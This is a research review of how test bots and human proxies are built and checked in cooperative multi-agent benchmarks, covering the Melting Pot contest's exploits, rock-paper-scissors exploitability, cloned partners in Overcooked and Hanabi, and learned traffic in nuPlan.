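In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) measured how far related partners can inflate a score. They simulated a humanoid robot that takes a parcel from a partner's hand. They trained the receiving robot and the giver together, then repeated the training with a second seed. They tested each receiver with its own giver, the giver from the other run, and scripted givers that neither receiver had encountered. A handover counted as a success only if the parcel stayed supported throughout and the robot didn't press too hard on the partner's hand.

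| Giver | Receiver from the first run | Receiver from the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with this receiver | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| Trained in the other run | 96.0% | 79.5% |
| Scripted | 30.5% | 30.5% |

Testing each receiver with the giver from the other run would have overestimated its success with the scripted givers by a factor of 3.1 for one receiver and 2.6 for the other. The two givers had never trained together, but both learned to offer the parcel immediately because any delay reduced their reward. Both receivers therefore learned to grab it at a fixed moment. Using saved copies of earlier givers during training did not help, because those copies had the same timing.

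Khoshnazar and colleagues confirmed the cause by changing one thing at a time. When they made a receiver's own giver wait one second, success fell from 95.0% to 6.0% in one run and from 87.0% to 33.5% in the other. When they made the scripted givers prompt, fast and smooth, success with them rose to 80.0% and 65.0%.

The receivers then got more practice with givers that waited for a random time of up to one second. Success with the scripted givers rose to about 80% in both runs, while the same amount of extra practice without the delays left it at 35.0% and 41.0%. The improvement also shows that the task was possible with the scripted givers, so the receivers caused most of the earlier failures.

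By this stage the scripted givers were no longer fully independent of the tested receivers. Khoshnazar and colleagues had used them to find the fault, and their starting times, between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds, overlapped with the delays in the new training. The researchers therefore ran scenarios they had not used to find the fault, including one with givers that started later than any delay in training. In that scenario, success rose from 23.5% to 77.0% in the first run and from 11.0% to 55.5% in the second. The second run's drop from 80% to 55.5% suggests that some of its improvement depended on delays like those in training.

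The study used only two training seeds, each supplying the other's sibling, so the factor of three is a rough figure for one task. All tests were in simulation, and the scripted givers follow rules that the researchers wrote, so they may be harder or easier to work with than a person.

A selection based on event counts could also easily have missed the fault. A prompt giver and a late one require the same reach, grasp and hold from the receiver, so the best responses to them could have identical event counts and a determinant of 0. The selection would then drop one giver as a duplicate, unless the designer had also recorded when each event happened.

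## Finding out how the bots can be exploited

A bot may behave as specified, work with unfamiliar agents and differ from the other bots in its set, yet still let agents score well through a trick its designers didn't intend to reward. The scores of the exploiters that set the upper end of the range indicate roughly how much reward agents can get from a scenario's bots, but not how they get it. In 2023, a public contest gave outsiders a reason to look for such tricks in Melting Pot.

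### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that drew over 600 participants and offered $10,000 in prizes. Each team entered a focal population for each of four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms and the eight-player prisoner's dilemma. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward from walls painted in their own colour, and they can break into a neighbour's room. Two hits from the zapping beam remove a player for the rest of the episode.

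The organisers wanted to promote cooperative intelligence, which they define as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. They took the bots from Melting Pot or built new ones by the same process, including the check of 10 to 30 episodes. Teams could study the code and bots of 22 public scenarios, but 51 others were hidden.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
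|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 hidden | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During the ten-day practice phase, teams saw their scores on 12 hidden scenarios and could revise their agents. Each team then chose up to three of its entries for the final, where only the best one counted.

The scoring rules are on the contest page of AIcrowd (2023), which hosted the event. In each scenario, the worst baseline from Melting Pot 2.0 scored 0 and the best scored 1. A team that beat the best baseline scored above 1, with no upper limit. A team's final score was the average of its scores on the four substrates, each of which was the average over that substrate's scenarios.

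### A signal that the bots don't give

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program for each substrate instead of training agents. In Territory: Rooms, the program first tries to identify the bots. Its agents start each episode by turning and firing their painting beam in a fixed sequence, and they treat any neighbour that does something else as a bot. Agents that meet later fire the same beam to identify themselves. Each agent has only eight other players to identify itself to, so the program also classes any player that fires the beam more than eight times as a bot.

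The agents then paint any wall that is unclaimed or belongs to a bot. After 70 steps, they start breaking through walls to reach others. They stay out of the bots' zapping range where they can, and they keep track of when each bot last fired, because it has to wait before firing again.

In Clean Up, the winner's agents line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others eat apples for the rest of the episode. The first cleaner may leave for the orchard once it has seen two other players in the water, and the second once it has seen three. Trivedi and colleagues describe an episode with bots that clean when a focal agent does. In it, a team used this kind of line-up to get the bots cleaning and then left to eat.

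Trivedi and colleagues describe five of the leading entries in detail, and three of them relied on recognition signals. Team monkey_king also used a line-up in Clean Up. Team rookie planned to turn its agents blue in Allelopathic Harvest, where players take on the colour of the berries they plant and blue is unpopular, but it had confused the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day. A fourth team, MeltingTeam, believed that the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with teammates and defect against bots. It could not easily use the images to tell teammates from bots, so it trained its agents to cooperate.

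These signals work like the handshakes that saboteur bots learn, except that here the tested agents use them. The rules banned communication between agents except through visible actions, so the signals were allowed.

Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with poor returns, and the problem was worse among hand-written programs than among learned policies. In one episode, two focal agents removed the only bot and then shared the territory.

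### What the organisers concluded

The first of three lessons that Trivedi and colleagues draw is that hand-written programs overfitted to the focal score more than learned policies did. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and they had not anticipated teams that wrote their own rules. Those teams could watch where a program did badly, adjust a rule and try again, and the games were simple enough for this to work well. Melting Pot's own exploiters are learning agents, so a designer who relies on them alone may miss exploits that a programmer would find.

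The second lesson is that averaging scores across substrates can reward uneven performance. The top two teams did very well in a few substrates and badly in the others, which the organisers say a ranking based on separate substrate scores would have prevented. In an invented example, a team that scores 2.4, 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2 averages 1.1 and finishes ahead of a team that scores 1.0 everywhere. High scores are easier to get in a scenario where every baseline did badly, because even a modest return there can be several times the baseline's. The organisers also say the hidden scenarios may have resembled the public ones more than they expected, and they recommend more varied ones. Their third lesson is to score entries on several measures of welfare, so that harming the bots lowers a team's score.

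The ranking is unlikely to be due to chance. It stayed the same when the organisers replaced the mean with the interquartile mean over episodes, although the teams' scores moved closer together.

Trivedi and colleagues built capability profiles for eight entries to find out what each team was good at. A profile has eight abilities: one for each substrate, and one each for playing as a resident, playing as a visitor, defence and flexibility. To predict a score, the model compares each ability with what the scenario demands, converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies these numbers together, along with a noise term. Because it multiplies them, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

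The winner had the lowest prisoner's dilemma ability of the eight, but did well as a visitor, in defence and in flexibility. Its program favours "defect" resources regardless of its next partner, which probably lost it points against grim reciprocators, the bots in three of the six public prisoner's dilemma scenarios. The low-ranked team 11 was the best of the eight in Allelopathic Harvest.

The profiles predicted scores in unseen scenarios with a mean squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.042 when using each team's average. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each test held out only a tenth of the 51 scenarios, or about five per team. A standard machine-learning model had a lower error, 0.012, but it doesn't produce a profile. The profiles also leave out the bots' returns, so an agent that succeeds by removing bots may merely appear to be good at defence.

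### Exploitation that a scenario invites

Some scenarios are designed to reward exploitation. In Running with Scissors, a "gullible" bot watches what its opponent collects and then collects whatever beats it. Leibo and colleagues recommend feinting toward rock until the bot goes for paper, then collecting scissors. An agent that wins this way has shown the skill the scenario is meant to test.

But their results don't show that the feint works. The exploiter trained on this scenario averaged 0.00 points and the best ordinary agent averaged 0.02, far less than exploiters scored against the bots that always play the same object. Either the bot is less gullible than its name suggests or none of the agents learned to feint. Testing a hand-written feint against the bot would show which explanation is right.

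Several of the contest's public scenarios also rewarded the conduct that the organisers later criticised. In one, a single focal agent visits seven bots that cooperate unconditionally in the prisoner's dilemma, and Agapiou and colleagues state that unconditional defection earns the most. They add that the bots use up the "cooperate" resources, which makes it hard to score well by cooperating. Each defection also leaves the cooperating bot with nothing, so a team that follows the scenario's description will earn a high return for its focal agent and a low one for the bots.

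Two public scenarios in Territory: Rooms contain bots that do nothing. Agapiou and colleagues note that any player can easily zap such a bot out of the game, and that a focal agent surrounded by eight of them can earn a very high reward. They also call it rational, in their notes for the related game Territory: Open, to claim every wall after removing all the idle competitors. Leibo and colleagues earlier advised zapping an overactive bot in Territory: Open before it got in the way. Removing a bot and dividing its territory is therefore close to what the researchers recommend in some of the scenario notes.

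Telling teammates from bots is sometimes part of the task. In one prisoner's dilemma scenario from the first release, Leibo and colleagues advise focal agents to defect on two unfamiliar cooperators, but to identify them carefully to avoid defecting on one another. An agent that does this by watching how players behave has learned something about its partners. If it relies on a prearranged signal instead, it learns only who wrote each player's program, and the same signal would work equally well with almost any bot. Such a signal is a loophole because a test of adapting to strangers then rewards agents for detecting them.

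### Faults in the bots, the metric and the scenarios

The contest revealed few ways in which the bots violated their specifications. The bots could hardly have resisted the recognition signals without copying them, and checking the bots alone would not have revealed that weakness.

The Clean Up reciprocators may be an exception. According to the notes by Leibo and colleagues, these bots count each other as cleaners. If three bots each clean while they see two others cleaning, then once someone has set them going, they will keep cleaning after every focal agent has left, even though they are meant to reward cooperation. Designers could prevent this by having the bots count only focal players, since Melting Pot's events can record who took part.

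The metric caused most of the trouble. The organisers' definition of cooperative intelligence includes everyone's welfare, but the score counted only the focal players' rewards. The organisers relied on choosing scenarios in which an agent could score well while promoting everyone's welfare. Teams seeking the highest score had no reason to promote welfare if another strategy scored higher.

The hidden scenarios made tuning easier because their bots came from the same process as the public ones, although the numbers of players and the mix of bots varied. The 12 practice scenarios were also among the final 51, so teams had already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final test. Eight teams, not necessarily the same eight, beat the best baseline in every phase, which would be expected if the hidden scenarios posed much the same problems as the public ones. More varied scenarios would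 probably have hurt the specialised programs, but would not have stopped agents from signalling to each other and taking the bots' territory.

### Measuring what happens to the bots

Leibo and colleagues define two secondary metrics that would have drawn attention to the problem. Background per-capita return is the bots' average return, rescaled in the same way as the focal score. Background positive-income equality measures how evenly the bots share what they earn:

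Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ⁺ − rⱼ⁺|) / (2m × Σᵢ rᵢ⁺)

m is the number of bots, and rᵢ⁺ is the return of bot i, with any negative return counted as zero. The double sum adds the differences in return between every pair of bots, counting each pair twice. Suppose four bots have returns of 25, 15, 0 and 0. The six pairs differ by 10, 25, 25, 15, 15 and 0, which add up to 90, so the double sum is 180. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 40 gives 0.56, so Q is 0.44.

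| Returns of four bots (invented) | Average return | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 25, 15, 0, 0 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 40, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 20, 20, −30, −30 | −5 | 0.50 |

The two metrics need to appear together. The first three groups have the same average, and only the equality figure shows that some bots got nothing. The fourth group has perfect equality because the focal agents took nearly everything from every bot. In the last group, the two bots that lost 30 points are counted in the equality figure as if they had earned zero.

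Leibo and colleagues describe the equality measure as 0 when only one bot has a positive return, but their formula gives 1/m, which is 0.25 for four bots. With a single bot, it gives 1 if the bot earns anything and is undefined otherwise, so it would be useless in the episode where two agents removed the only bot. The published comparisons also leave out scenarios in which focal agents outnumber bots, because there are too few bots to give a good sample. A lone bot among several focal agents is easy to exploit, so a tester interested in exploitation should include these scenarios and report at least the average return.

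On average, the bots earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. In Chicken, a game in which two aggressive players both do badly, prosocial partners greatly raised the bots' average return but made their incomes slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest that not every bot could find a prosocial partner to exploit.

Some harm doesn't show up in either metric. A bot that does nothing in Territory: Rooms earns zero whether the focal agents leave it alone or remove it. The altruistic bots in Clean Up rarely eat, so their returns are low with any partner. The tester therefore has to compare the bots' return with what the same bots earn alongside other focal agents, and count removals separately.

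A simpler measure is the total reward of all players. Agapiou and colleagues reject it for the whole suite because it is always zero in zero-sum games. None of the contest's four games is zero-sum, so the organisers could have used it.

### Bots as one another's exploiters

A designer can look for exploitable bots by having the bots play each other, which requires no training. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) do this in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their 43 programs come from two tournaments held in the early 2000s, and some of the programs are weak on purpose. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and in each round the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1.

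A bot's exploitability is the amount by which its best response beats it. Finding the best response can take too much computation, so Lanctot and colleagues also calculate within-population exploitability, which is the most that any of the 43 bots wins from it on average. This ranged from 1.2 to the maximum of 1,000, with a mean of 316.1. The bot with the lowest figure plays at random and cannot really be exploited. An opponent's average score over 1,000 matches against it has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the highest of the 43 averages will usually be a little above zero.

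To see how much this low-compute check misses, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each bot, often for millions of matches, and took the best result. The mean measured exploitability rose to 420.3. The low-compute check had found 75.2% of the exploitability that training found, and between 50% and 100% for most individual bots.

Even the trained opponents can do worse than the best response, because they were given at most the last ten rounds. One bot plays a fixed sequence derived from the digits of pi. An opponent programmed with that sequence would win all 1,000 rounds.

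To rank players, Lanctot and colleagues subtract within-population exploitability from the average return against the population:

| Bot | Combined score | Average return | Within-population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 284.50 | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| IocaineBot | 250.00 | 255.00 | 5.00 |
| BioPic | 159.70 | 196.36 | 36.66 |
| PhasenBott | 120.54 | 232.25 | 111.71 |

PhasenBott won more than BioPic on average but ranked four places below it, because one opponent could win more than 100 points from it. The combined score is a sensible way to choose a strong player, but a test's designers may want weak bots too. A bot that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent that always plays paper, and the rock specialist in Running with Scissors is meant to be exploitable in this way.

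The check needs one change for games like Clean Up. In rock-paper-scissors, the bot loses whatever the exploiter wins, but in Clean Up a high return may come from cooperating well. The designer could instead compare the highest return any partner gets with the return for the conduct the scenario is meant to reward. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, this gap is 1 point for the copying bot and 10 for the faulty bot that always cooperates. A large gap is a reason to watch recordings of the best partner and find out what it is doing.

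### Attacking, hiding and replacing the bots

The contest turned into an attack on the bots, but only after the organisers had settled the scenarios and the score. Designers could arrange such an attack before release, starting with the methods that take the least work. They could put the other bots and some older agents in the focal places, then train exploiters with several algorithms, and finally offer programmers a prize for the highest-scoring script. They would then have to decide what to do about each trick. A feint against a gullible bot can stay, but reciprocators that keep each other working need a new rule. For recognition signals, the designers would have to change the test, perhaps by filling the focal places with agents from different teams, though it would then no longer measure how a population copes with a few outsiders. Finding no trick is only weak evidence that none exists,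 since a more inventive attacker may find one later.

Hiding the bots protects against tricks that depend on their details, such as how many cleaners a reciprocator waits for or when a bot changes from cleaning to eating. It does not protect against signals between teammates. Hiding the bots also becomes less effective as they are used. At two entries a day, a team could get about 20 sets of scores from the contest's practice phase, and the organisers planned to publish all 51 hidden scenarios afterwards.

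Hidden bots may also be easy to predict from public ones. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network on matches among 30 of their 43 bots to predict each bot's next move. It was right 69.1% of the time for those bots and 55.7% of the time for matches among the other 13. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The 43 bots had many independent authors, so bots from a single laboratory's process may have even more in common.

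Seeing the bots doesn't always help, though. MeltingTeam tried training its agents with the public bots, found little improvement and dropped the idea. Secrecy also makes quality control harder, because outsiders can't check a hidden bot's rules or spot errors in a scenario's description. Designers could reduce this problem by letting an independent group inspect the hidden bots.

Replacing the bots regularly limits how long anyone can tune an agent to them, but old and new scores can't then be compared directly. Suppose last year's best agent scored 0.80 with the old bots and this year's scores 0.70 with the new ones. If last year's agent gets only 0.60 with the new bots, the field has improved even though the top score has fallen. The designers can find this out only if they have kept the old agents working. Repeating the contest's final would take 4,080 episodes per entry, or 93,840 for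 one entry from each of the 23 teams. Keeping some old bots in each new set would take less work, but entrants would know those bots best. For their next contest, the organisers planned to use agents based on language models in a different environment, Concordia, where the 2023 entries could not play.

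## Checking bots that stand in for human partners

Designers who use bots in place of people often treat the scores as a forecast of how agents would do with people. The forecast is only as good as the bots' resemblance to people in the ways that matter for the task. In a kitchen, it matters whether a person steps aside for someone carrying soup, but probably not which apron they choose. It can be hard to guess in advance which behaviors matter. In the simulated parcel handover, for example, the receivers failed mainly because of the givers' timing.

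### Behavioural cloning

Most human proxies come from behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict what a recorded player did next. Each training example pairs what the player could observe at one moment with the action they chose. The network gives every possible action a probability, and training reduces the average loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the player's action. The loss is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Training ignores the game's reward, so a clone copies people's habits whether or not they help.

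Predicting one move is easier than playing a whole game. A clone's own mistakes can take it into positions that no recorded player reached, so it has no examples of what to do there. It then makes more mistakes and moves further from the data. If a clone has a 1% chance of leaving familiar positions at each step, its chance of staying in them through a 400-step episode is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. In a test, an unfamiliar agent can also push the clone into such positions, especially if the recorded players had only played with other people.

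### The Overcooked proxies

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced Overcooked-AI and its best-known human proxies in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They recorded pairs of people recruited online playing the game, and kept between 12 and 17 games for each of five kitchens after removing incomplete games and those with very low scores. They split each kitchen's games into two groups and trained a clone on each group. Agents could train with one clone, while the other, the human proxy, served only for testing.

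The split kept agents from practising with the bot they would be tested with, but the two clones still had the same network design and learned from players recruited in the same way. Carroll and colleagues trained five versions of each and chose a pair by hand, preferring a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone. In three kitchens, most of the clones did about as well with a copy of themselves as an average person did with another person. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so low scores in those kitchens may partly reflect a weak proxy.

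The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action once it has been in the same position for three or more steps. They noticed no significant unintended effects on the clones' behaviour.

But the rule changes what the test measures. Overcooked has six actions. If only one of them would free the proxy and each is equally likely, it escapes after six random actions on average. An agent that blocks a corridor therefore loses a little time before the proxy moves out of its way. In Coordination Ring, agents trained by self-play kept walking in one direction and colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. The proxy can give way by chance, without adapting to its partner.

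The rule could also interrupt sensible waiting. A soup takes 20 steps to cook, and a person might stand by the pot with a dish until it is ready. A proxy that follows the rule as written would start acting at random after three steps. To measure the effect, a tester could count how often the rule is triggered with each agent, then repeat the test with a limit of ten steps. If the agents rank differently, their ranking depends on the rule as well as on the recorded people.

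Clones with no such randomness can be worse. In a separate experiment, Carroll and colleagues made the clones deterministic so that a planning program could predict them. The planner and the proxy often got stuck in loops until the end of the game and earned little or no reward.

The researchers also tested their agents with 60 people. An agent trained with the clone had done far better with the proxy than agents trained only with other agents. With people, it did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. It was therefore the best agent overall with both the proxy and people, but its lead was smaller with people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits during the game, which the proxy could not do.

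Some people also watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. The proxy would not have learned this behavior from cooperative games. The main results leave out 41 games, many of them because of such behavior. With all games included, the clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding uncooperative players makes sense in a study of cooperation, but a company's customers may include such people.

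Researchers still use the 2019 recordings. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), the test proxies learn from five games per kitchen, and from only three in Forced Coordination. Each game has two players, so a proxy meant to represent people in general has learned from at most ten people.

### The Hanabi challenge

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues had far more data and checked their proxies much more thoroughly in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). Their proxies play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players work together to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, scoring a point for each card played correctly, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one to recover a hint token, or uses one of the eight tokens to point out all the cards of one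 colour or number in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

A hint conveys few facts, so experienced players use conventions to add meaning, such as "play this card now" or "don't discard this card." The researchers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, all played by people who used a shared set of conventions called H-Group.

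They built two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games. Each began as a clone with a memory of the game so far. The researchers then improved it through reinforcement learning in self-play, while penalising it for moving away from the clone. Training minimises

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D, where D = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a)), summed over actions a

L is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, p(a) is the clone's probability for an action, and q(a) is the proxy's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the clone's and proxy's probabilities are the same. Suppose the clone assigns a probability of 0.8 to a hint and 0.2 to a discard. A proxy that assigns 0.5 to each has a D of 0.19, while one that assigns 0.1 to the hint and 0.9 to the discard has a D of 1.36. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four proxies.

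Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the clones' worst failures:

| Proxy | Clone's average score | Proxy's average score | Clone's games scoring zero | Proxy's games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, A | 19.6 | 22.55 | 11.42% | 0.10% |
| Two players, B | 19.0 | 22.97 | 17.70% | 0.04% |
| Three players, A | 5.2 | 20.88 | 75.82% | 0.34% |
| Three players, B | 7.3 | 21.21 | 66.02% | 0.20% |

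These are self-play scores. People in the recorded games averaged 23.09 with two players and 22.94 with three, so the three-player proxies remain about two points weaker than the people they represent. The lowest recorded scores were 1 and 2, which suggests that the data contain no games in which a team lost all its lives. That may be one reason the clones handled trouble so badly.

### Four checks for human likeness

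High scores alone would not show that the proxies still played like people, so Dizdarević and colleagues first paired them with the original clones, expecting any lost conventions to cause failures. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies. In teams of two clones and one proxy, the median score was at least 17 in every combination, though the means were much lower because many games still ended in zero. The proxies had evidently kept conventions that worked with the clones. But each proxy started as a clone and was penalized for departing from it, so this is weaker evidence than success with people would be.

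The researchers then tested how well the proxies predicted human moves in games kept out of training. The two-player proxies' most likely action matched the person's 63% of the time, and the three-player proxies' matched 43% and 44% of the time. These rates were about 3 to 8 percentage points lower than the clones'. Since several moves may be reasonable, the researchers also checked whether the person's move was among the proxy's top two choices with two players, which it was 82% of the time, or its top three with three players, which it was 71% to 73% of the time.

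They also compared two measures of playing style. Information per play is the average share of a card's two attributes, colour and number, that the player knows when playing it. A player who plays three cards, knowing both attributes of the first, one of the second and neither of the third, scores 0.5. Communicativeness is the share of turns on which the player gives a hint, counting only turns when a token is available.

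| Players | Source | Information per play | Communicativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Recorded people | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Two | Proxies | 0.43 and 0.44 | 0.45 and 0.48 |
| Three | Recorded people | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Three | Proxies | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.47 and 0.46 |

The figures are close, but averages can hide large differences. A player who knows exactly one attribute of every card scores 0.5 for information per play, as does one who knows everything about half the cards and guesses the rest. The proxies' figures also come from games they played with each other, so they don't show how the proxies play with an unfamiliar partner whose moves confuse them.

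Finally, the researchers checked every move of one two-player game and judged that 88% followed the conventions. They describe the mistakes as human-like, usually a mix-up between two conventions. But one mistake looks more persistent than that, since a player that should have played its blue 3 failed to do so on three turns in a row. One game is too few to estimate an error rate, and there is no comparable figure for human players.

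An additional experiment shows why the penalty was necessary. The researchers trained two-player agents from a single clone with different values of λ and had each play 5,000 games with itself:

| Weight on staying close to the clone (λ) | Perfect games | Games scoring zero | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
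| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

Without the penalty, the agent never scored zero and scored higher on average than the clone, but it cooperated badly with the clone and predicted only half as many human moves. A designer who looked only at its average score would not have noticed that it had lost human conventions.

### Controlled access

Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server and withhold most of the data. Entrants to the challenge can train with 3,079 published games. They register their evaluation in advance and receive a private key for a single run of 1,000 games in each setting they enter. During the run, the server shows an agent only what its player would see. The results go on a public leaderboard. An optional extra task tests how well the agent predicts human moves in unpublished games.

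Entrants get one run, so they have much less chance to tune their agents than in the Melting Pot contest, which allowed two entries a day. As with other hidden bots, outsiders can look for faults such as the missed blue 3 only in their own games.

### Would people rank the agents the same way?

None of the four checks measures whether the proxies rank new agents as people would. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the final validation requires people to play with the proxies, and leave this to future work. Comparing the proxies' rankings with people's would also require people to play with the tested agents.

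The challenge's results show that predicting people and cooperating with the proxies are different skills. In the two-player setting, a clone trained on the published games predicted human moves better than any other entry but averaged only 2.12 points with the proxies. An agent trained as the best response to such a clone averaged 19.41 points, though it predicted human moves very badly. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a bot is a good substitute for a human partner.

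An agent that used no human data came first on the leaderboard, with 21.04 points. It was trained with off-belief learning, a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes an earlier contest with a different result, in which 21 people played with seven agents. The winner, which had trained with a clone of Kantack that matched 64% of 376 recorded decisions, averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an agent labelled "off-belief". The leaderboard's order may therefore not hold for every group of people, but this does not prove that the proxies rank agents wrongly, because the winning agents, the players and perhaps the version of off-belief learning were different.

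The choice of people can even reverse a ranking. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, had 56 testers play Hanabi with an unfamiliar human expert and with an agent trained as the best response to a clone. These were the average scores, leaving out two newcomers:

| Testers | With a human expert | With the clone-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
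| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 |

The human expert was a better partner than the agent for other experts but a worse one for everyone else. The groups were small, but the differences were large. A proxy based on expert play would probably have ranked the human expert first, and one based on beginners' play would have ranked the agent first.

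The same study shows that testing an agent with the clone it trained with can overstate how well it plays with people. The agent averaged 23.19 points with its clone but 16.73 with the 56 testers. The clone averaged only 19.72 when paired with itself. Hu and colleagues suspect that the agent had overfitted to the clone's flaws. Reinforcement learning can find odd moves that happen to prompt good play from a clone but would confuse a person.

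The clone was trained on about 240,000 games from the website BoardGameArena, where the average score was 15.88. The two-player games used to train the challenge's proxies averaged 23.09, so those proxies represent a more skilled and more uniform group. An agent's score with them is best read as a forecast of how it would score with players who know the H-Group conventions.

Testing even that forecast would take many games. The testers' scores with the clone-trained agent had a standard error of 1.27 points over 56 games, which implies a standard deviation of about 9.5. At that spread, each agent would need about 720 independent games for a one-point difference between two agents to be twice its standard error. Fewer games would be needed if players' scores were more consistent. A practical study could choose four or five agents that are far apart on the leaderboard and check whether people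 put them in the same order, much as ZSC-Eval did in Overcooked.

### When the traffic changes the winner

The choice of proxy can matter a lot in driving simulators. The nuPlan benchmark uses recorded traffic to test planners, the programs that decide where a car should go. In its standard reactive tests, the surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of rules for keeping a suitable speed and distance from the car in front. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out that IDM cars cannot react to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, and warn that such passive traffic can hide planners' weaknesses and bias their ranking.

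Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM cars with cars controlled by a model trained on real driving. They scored the same planners on a set of difficult scenarios, using a measure that combines safety, comfort and progress:

| Planner | With IDM traffic | With learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with learned adjustments) | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
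| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Replay of the human driver's recorded path | 68.80 | 85.85 |

The two planners that ranked highest with IDM traffic fell behind both of the learned planners shown. On randomly chosen scenarios, the learned planners also gained ground, but PDM-Closed still ranked first, with 90.62 to Diffusion-Planner's 88.46. The winner therefore changed only in the difficult scenarios, where cars interact more.

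Peng and colleagues checked the traffic itself in eight-second simulations. The distribution of time to collision, which measures how soon two cars would hit each other if they carried on as they were, was much closer to real driving with the learned cars than with IDM cars. The learned cars' paths were also about as varied as real ones. IDM cars never left the road and rarely hit each other, but they collided with the tested car more often than real or learned cars did, so a bot that looks safer than people can still be a worse substitute for them.

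These checks support the claim that the learned traffic is more realistic, but the new ranking may also be biased. Only the cars most likely to interact with the tested car use the learned model, while the rest repeat their recorded movements. A scene that stays close to the recording will favor a replay of the human driver, and probably also planners that learned to imitate such recordings. IDM traffic may have given PDM-Closed a similar advantage, since that planner uses the IDM to drive.

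Results from *CaRL* (2025) suggest that IDM traffic does not simply favour rule-based planners over learned ones. On another set of nuPlan scenarios with IDM traffic, PDM-Closed beat Diffusion-Planner by 10 points, but CaRL, a planner trained with rewards instead of by imitation, beat PDM-Closed. Deciding which traffic gives the better forecast would require results from real roads. Until then, it is sensible to report results for several kinds, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) does with recorded, IDM and learned traffic.

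### Must test bots resemble future partners?

Researchers disagree about whether a test needs realistic partners. Some argue that test bots must match the partners an agent will meet in use. A planner that copes well with cars unlike any on the road has no obvious value to passengers. Unrealistic bots can also reward the wrong habits, as when a kitchen partner always gets out of the way after a few steps. Dizdarević and colleagues similarly argue for human-like partners on the grounds that success with people has value in itself.

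The opposing position is that bots need not behave like people when a test is meant to measure whether an agent can adapt in general. An agent's future partners may be unknown, and people change their behaviour once they start working with it, which recordings of people playing with each other cannot show. *BCR-DRL* (2024) uses cloned partners in Overcooked but adds a synthetic, partly random partner in another task to test generalisation. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about training, suggesting that individual human models need not be accurate if together they cover the range of human behaviour.

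If the bots are meant to match future partners, the designers must know who those partners will be, and the Hanabi results show that "people" is too broad a description. Testing general adaptability avoids that problem, but the designers then need another reason for including each bot, because the average score depends on the mix of bots.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the tester says what the score is meant to show. If it is a forecast about a particular group of people, the bots need data from that group and a comparison with its members' own results. If it is meant to show adaptability, the bots can be as strange as the designers like, provided that a good partner could succeed with them and nobody presents the average score as a forecast. ZSC-Eval's small comparison with people suggested that, even for forecasts, looking human may matter less than requiring the same skills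 from a partner as humans do.

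## Checking language models used as co-players and simulated users

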